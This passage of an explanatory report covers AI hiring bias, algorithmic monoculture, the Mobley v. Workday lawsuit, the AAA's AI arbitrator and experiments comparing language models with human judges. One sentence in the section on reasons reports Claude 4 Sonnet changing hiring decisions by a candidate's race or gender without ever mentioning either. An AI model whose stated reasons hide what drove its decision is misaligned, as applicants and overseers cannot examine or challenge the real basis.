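Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's gap of 2.1 percentage points was larger than the 1.6 points that Kline and his co-authors found among employers. But comparing the gaps in points is misleading because the employers called back roughly 24% of applicants, while GPT-3.5 advanced 91%. White names got about 7% more callbacks than Black names from the employers, whereas GPT-3.5 advanced white names only about 2% more often. However, GPT-3.5 rejected Black names about 27% more often than white ones.

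The newest models look better than the employers in the field experiments on either measure, since they have shown no significant racial gap. But the comparison is uneven, because the employers made real decisions without knowing they were in a study, while the models answered researchers' prompts. Neither kind of test shows whether the people chosen would have done the job well.

Keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee good hiring decisions. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions. They also cite research linking managers' overrides of test-based hiring recommendations to shorter employment, which suggests that some overrides make hiring worse.

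### One screener for many employers

A biased recruiter affects one firm's applicants, who can apply elsewhere. If many firms use the same model, they may all reject a candidate it underrates. Researchers call this reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture.

Bone and colleagues tested how often ten language models reject the same job candidates, using invented candidates in 76 occupations. Each candidate competed against one rival for a job, and the researchers counted how many models usually preferred the rival. If each model had chosen independently and at random, at least nine would have preferred the rival for about 1% of candidates. At least nine did so for 5.6% of candidates before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

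Much of the agreement probably reflected better judgement, because post-training also made the models pay more attention to qualifications. But post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Candidates over 40, whom the models could identify from their graduation dates, faced this near-unanimous rejection 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. Tests that change only the name don't detect this bias. A rejection in the experiment meant losing to one particular rival, so the figures don't measure how many people would fail to find any job.

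The best evidence on real applicants comes from software that isn't a language model. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, recommended whom to consider based on how applicants played online games. Its software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If those decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected for all four, but 10% were.

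The researchers then looked for the same pattern in Kline's field experiment, where applicants applied to many different employers. The number of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. This supports the idea that a shared vendor causes repeated rejections, although the two data sets differ in the kinds of jobs and the countries they cover.

A shared screener is also easier to examine. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. No one could ask 495 managers to reconsider the same 939 people. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines whether monoculture is as bad as critics claim, and treats the loss of information as one of the stronger objections, because if every firm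 rejects the same people, nobody learns which of them would have done well.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers that use Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1.30 a.m. on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. He sued Workday in February 2023. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if unintentionally.

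The case has moved forward in stages, all before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco:

- In July 2024 she let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports.
- In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim. More than 15,000 have done so.
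- On 22 June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss the revised complaint. She allowed claims under California law even for applicants and jobs in other states, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).
- In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify class claims over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of people.

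Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the group bringing age claims. It argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and configure the tools differently, so one trial can't answer the question for everyone. It also says nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications. The plaintiffs are challenging three features. One compares the skills in a CV with a job advertisement, and Workday says most customers never used it (Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026)). Lin plans a hearing on certification in March 2027.

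No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday says its technology considers only qualifications, not race, age or disability. But Smart Check treated groups unequally even though it left out nationality and gender. The plaintiffs say Workday's tools also treat groups unequally, by relying on clues such as gaps in employment, which illness or disability can cause.

### The law in late 2026

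US regulators usually screen for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule. It compares the share of each group that an employer selects, so it resembles statistical parity more than the error-rate definitions in the COMPAS dispute. If an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. A 2025 executive order discourages federal agencies from relying on disparate impact, but private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue over it, as lawyers explain on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

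Some states and cities have added their own rules. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But employers have much freedom to decide whether the law covers them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that this has limited its effect. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. California has banned firing decisions made by AI alone, so a person must decide, as one did at Andon Labs when Luna recommended a dismissal.

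The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so providers and employers must, among other things, assess and monitor them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems. Until then, applicants in the EU must rely mainly on existing discrimination and data protection law.

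### Equal treatment in tests and equal outcomes in use

In simple tests, recent models have come close to treating Black and white names equally on average, but a name may still affect an individual's result. GPT-5.4 mini had no significant racial gap in Gao's test, yet in 7.4% of pairs it advanced one candidate and rejected an otherwise identical one. These decisions nearly balanced out, with 871 favouring the white name and 904 the Black name. Some may be random variation between runs, but a rejected applicant would still have lost an interview for no good reason.

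*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar instability in almost a million CV summaries written by four models. Changing the applicant's name left the facts largely the same but sometimes altered the praise and criticism. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions became less stable but did not consistently favour one group. An audit that looks only for a gap between groups could miss this instability.

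Nobody has yet shown that a language model produces equal outcomes when it screens real applicants. Showing this would require an employer's records, analysed separately for each job because combined figures can hide disparities. Across all jobs together, pymetrics software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants. The true share may be higher because many applicants had not stated their race. No comparable records exist for a language model, and the Workday case may be the first to force a vendor to produce detailed evidence about its own tools.

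## AI arbitrators and experiments with AI judges

Job applicants rarely learn why software rejected them, but people in a legal dispute expect both sides to present their case and a reasoned decision to follow. Language models now draft such decisions in one small part of private arbitration, and researchers have given models the same cases as human judges. The drafting and the experiments both bear on Amodei's hope that AI could make legal decisions more impartial.

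### How the AAA's AI arbitrator works

In arbitration, the parties let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court, and the decision, called an award, is binding. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has run such cases for nearly a century. On 3 November 2025, the association and its international centre, jointly named AAA-ICDR, opened an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need only documents and no hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). A single arbitrator typically handles small disputes of this kind for a fixed fee, according to *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* (Evenchik, Brauer and Martin, 2025). Unless both parties opt in to the AI arbitrator, the case goes to a human arbitrator.

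Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 for unpaid work and the building's owner replies that the roof leaks. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) sets out the steps such a case would follow:

1. The roofer uploads the contract, invoices and legal authorities. The software writes a description of them, which the roofer can edit.
2. The owner files a response, and further replies may follow.
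3. The software lists possible conflicts of interest for the parties to confirm. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party can object.
4. The software summarises the case, and both parties check the summary and comment on it.
5. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, then settles the structure of the legal analysis, such as whether the leaks excuse the owner from paying.
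6. The software writes the analysis and a draft award.
7. The arbitrator checks the reasoning and the outcome, revises them if necessary and issues the award.

Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) explains that the arbitrator is responsible for the final award and has special training in the tool. But the summary shapes how the arbitrator first sees the case. If it leaves out an email in which the owner accepted the finished roof, the arbitrator may never look for the email. The main protection against this is the parties' comments. Each party has a good reason to spot omissions that hurt its case, but a party without a lawyer may not know which ones matter.

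Based on early testing, the AAA estimates that its tool cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25% compared with ordinary documents-only construction arbitrations. These estimates do not cover the quality of the awards. There seem to be no public figures on how many awards the tool has drafted, how often arbitrators changed them or whether a losing party has challenged one. The share of drafts that arbitrators changed would be especially useful, though a share near zero could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them closely.

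Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The report does not connect that case to the AAA's tool.

*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) describes Arbitrus, a system that its developers say automates private arbitration for a flat $10,000 instead of $100,000. They also claim it already performs as well as human arbitrators, though they have a commercial interest in saying so.

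### One appeal for judges, students and GPT-4o

The best-known experiment on AI judges reuses a test that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed for people. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, they gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. They varied whether a precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal question, supported the lower court's decision, and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character, but the precedent had no detectable effect.

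*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, while the students' decisions did the opposite.

With only 31 judges, each comparison sets about 15 people against 16, and a sample that small would miss a real difference of 25 percentage points more than half the time. The precedent was also weak, so the judges may have had good reason to discount it. But a larger experiment makes chance a less likely explanation for the lack of effect. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent.

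In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the appeal that the 31 judges had decided. Like the students, GPT-4o was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%, while sympathy swayed the judges 65% of the time. The 65% isn't comparable with the other two figures. Each judge saw only one version of the case, so nobody could observe whether a judge changed sides, and the figure probably describes how the judges with the sympathetic defendant ruled as a group.

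Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it explicitly to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

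The two scholars don't conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. They write, in a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport in the journal of the American Bankruptcy Institute, that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students do, and that few people think students judge better than professionals. This second argument depends on experience improving the skill being tested, but years on the bench may teach a judge more about handling witnesses and lawyers than about applying a precedent to a written file.

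### Newer models and a car accident

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, repeats a second human experiment. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident. For the experiment, half the judges sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied which state the accident happened in and which party was more sympathetic.

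They found weak evidence at best that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every condition, according to passages of the follow-up that readers quoted on Hacker News. According to the same passages, some other language models departed from the law, as the judges had.

| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
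|---|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | War crimes appeal | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | War crimes appeal | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | War crimes appeal | Strong | None detected |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | Weak at best | None detected |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Car accident | Followed every time | None |

The perfect scores depend on Posner and Saran counting any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did. They concede that a judge applying a loose standard may be using the discretion it allows. The human study may also have been in the models' training data, since it had been public for years. The test was narrow, with only one question about a car accident. A model that answered correctly in all of 300 runs would very likely have an error rate below 1% on that case, but we would still know little about its error rate on others.

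### Why consistency is the strongest argument

Klerman and Spamann's experiment is unusually good evidence of how much judges differ. In court records, two judges may reach different results because they heard different cases. Klerman and Spamann gave real judges a realistic amount of time, randomly assigned which version of the case each judge got, and registered their plan in advance. In their summary, which Lutzi (2023) posted under the title *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, they report that decisions were less predictable than they expected, even under seemingly clear rules.

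If 60% of judges would apply Kansas law to a certain accident and 40% would apply Nebraska law, two people with identical accidents and randomly assigned judges would get different law 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Judges also differ in graver decisions. Researchers who studied US asylum cases found that some judges grant asylum in a high share of their cases and others almost never do.

A single model with fixed instructions could remove most of the variation that comes from who decides a case. Consistency is also easier to prove than accuracy. Lawyers disagree about the right answer in many disputes, so nobody can score those decisions as correct or incorrect, but anyone with access to the system can submit the same file 100 times and count how many different results it gives.

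The benefit of consistency depends on everyone using the same model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. If two parties with the same contract each consulted a different one of these models, they would get opposite advice in about 96% of cases, a far bigger difference than between most judges. An institution can at least choose one model and publish how it behaves before any dispute arises, whereas people in court usually can't choose their judge.

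### When following the rule is unjust

A system that never departs from a rule will apply it even where the people who wrote the rule would have wanted an exception. Human judges also apply rules they dislike. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, says that when the law and evidence compel a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". But she can warn the lawyers that they would do better to settle, or add a footnote urging a higher court to reconsider.

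Posner and Saran's defence of judicial discretion would be stronger if judges departed from rules for recognisable reasons. They apparently did so in the war crimes appeal, where they favoured the sympathetic defendant. In the car accident case, the judges' decisions showed some bias towards plaintiffs but no such pattern, so some of what looks like mercy in human judging may be noise.

A human arbitrator who signs the award can still make exceptions. Because the draft records what the rule requires, an arbitrator who departs from it has to explain why, which makes exceptions easier to see and challenge than they are now. This works only if the arbitrator notices that the case is unusual. Applying rules strictly is also less troubling when two businesses negotiated the contract and want a predictable reading of it, although Posner and Saran doubt that there are many cases where strict application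 is desirable.

### The same error in every case

Suppose 1,000 subcontractors have disputes over the same standard clause. If human arbitrators misread it 10% of the time, about 100 subcontractors get the wrong result. If a model misreads it, all 1,000 may get the wrong result, with every error favoring the same side. The AAA trained its tool on more than 1,500 past construction awards, and Omer Er, an arbitration lawyer, warns in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* that these awards carry the biases of the people who wrote them. A human arbitrator who reviews one draft at a time would have difficulty seeing a pattern of errors that favor one side.

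An error that an AI arbitrator repeats is easier to find and correct than scattered errors. The developer can change the instructions once, rerun the old cases and identify everyone affected. In a public court, one successful appeal can also settle the correct interpretation for all later cases. Arbitration offers much less of this protection, because awards are usually private and US courts rarely overturn one just because the arbitrator misread the contract. The AAA would therefore have to look for repeated errors itself or let outsiders examine anonymised awards.

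### When wording changes the answer

A model's answer can depend on how someone phrases the question, as Rabanser and colleagues found with agents. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports a panel discussion in which one speaker concluded that language models "do not pass an ordinary reader test" because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. This seems to conflict with the result for GPT-4o, whose answer no rewording could change, but that is probably because GPT-4o had a precedent to follow. Small changes in phrasing can matter more when nothing settles what a word means, and the questions people take to court are often of this kind.

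The parties to an arbitration also write much of what the model reads. Dechert already advises them to organise their submissions for AI readability, with clear headings and concise statements. The AAA's Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, lets one party get a non-binding assessment that uses the same AI reasoning. A party could test several versions of its statement there and file the one with the best result, although its opponent could do the same.

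People are sensitive to presentation too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the order of evidence can influence even judges. An institution can measure this sensitivity in a model and act on it. For example, it could run each case five times with differently worded instructions and refer the case to a person unless all five results agree. If the model favors one side 60% of the time on a close case and the runs are independent, all five would agree only about 9% of the time, so a person would decide nearly all such cases. If it favors one side 99% of the time, a person would decide only about 5% of them. This check wouldn't catch an error that the model makes under every wording.

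### Reasons and someone to answer for them

The losing party is owed reasons that it can examine and challenge. A model writes fluent reasons, but in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner says it isn't clear that those reasons produced the decision. In the hiring experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet changed decisions when a candidate's race or gender changed and never mentioned either. Posner concedes that judges' published opinions also differ from how they really decide.

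A party can appeal an award without knowing what went on in the arbitrator's mind. If the award says that the owner accepted the roof on 3 May, the owner can produce an email that proves otherwise, whether a person or an AI wrote the award. This works for reasons that documents can confirm or refute. It works less well for judgements, such as which of two readings of a contract is more sensible, because a hidden bias could affect the decision without producing a false statement.

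Accountability is harder to provide. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article from Harvard's law journals, argues that producing the words of a legal interpretation doesn't make it legitimate, and that supporters of AI interpretation haven't explained what else is needed. The usual answer is to have a human sign the decision. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a model of judging in which AI helps write the opinion while the judge keeps final control and responsibility. The AAA's tool follows the same principle.

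The signature adds little if the person signing doesn't check the draft. Er warns that the arbitrator could become a "passive endorser", and a 40% lower fee leaves less money for careful reading. The institution could test its arbitrators by occasionally planting an error in a practice draft and counting how many find it. In the closest cases, which even a careful check may not settle, Posner still wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

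### Which disputes could come first

Small contract disputes between businesses are the most plausible next step. The evidence is on paper, the contract supplies most of the rules, both sides can consent, and the loser can probably absorb the cost of a wrong award. Lower fees would also make the most difference in small disputes. If an $8,000 claim costs $6,000 to arbitrate, the claimant may give up, but a 40% saving would cut the cost to $3,600. The AAA planned to extend its tool to other industries and higher-value claims during 2026, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*.

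AI could next decide minor public cases if people can choose it and ask for a human hearing afterwards. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal writer David Lat says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on his own traffic ticket. Errors in such cases are easy to correct, and a court could compare the AI's rulings with those of its judges before relying on the AI.

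Disputes that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth are much further off. The AAA calls its tool "not suitable" for live witnesses or complex facts, and none of the experiments with AI judges tested either. Criminal sentencing and child custody decisions have severe and sometimes irreversible consequences, and a defendant can't meaningfully opt out. Even when an employment dispute looks simple, an employee who signed the employer's standard arbitration clause has consented only in a limited sense. New questions of law are also a poor fit because the model has no settled rule to follow, so consistency would only mean making the same contestable choice each time.

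In the courts, AI is more likely to spread through judges' own use of it than through AI judges. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some way. One appellate judge disclosed in his opinion that he had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping under an insurance policy, although the answer didn't decide the case. Posner expects other judges to use such tools without always admitting it. Unlike the AAA's users, the parties in those cases couldn't check an AI summary the judge had read, or object to it, before the ruling.
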